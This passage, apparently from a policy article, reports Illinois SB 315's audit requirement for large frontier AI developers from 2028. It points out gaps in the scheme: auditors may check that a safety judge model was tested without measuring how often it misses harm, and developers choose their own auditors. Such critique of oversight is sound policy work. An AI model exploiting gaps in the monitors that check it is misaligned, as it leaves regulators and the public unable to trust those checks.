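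According to MINT Research, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The auditor may confirm that a company tested its judge as promised without measuring how often the judge misses harm. Each developer will also hire its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.
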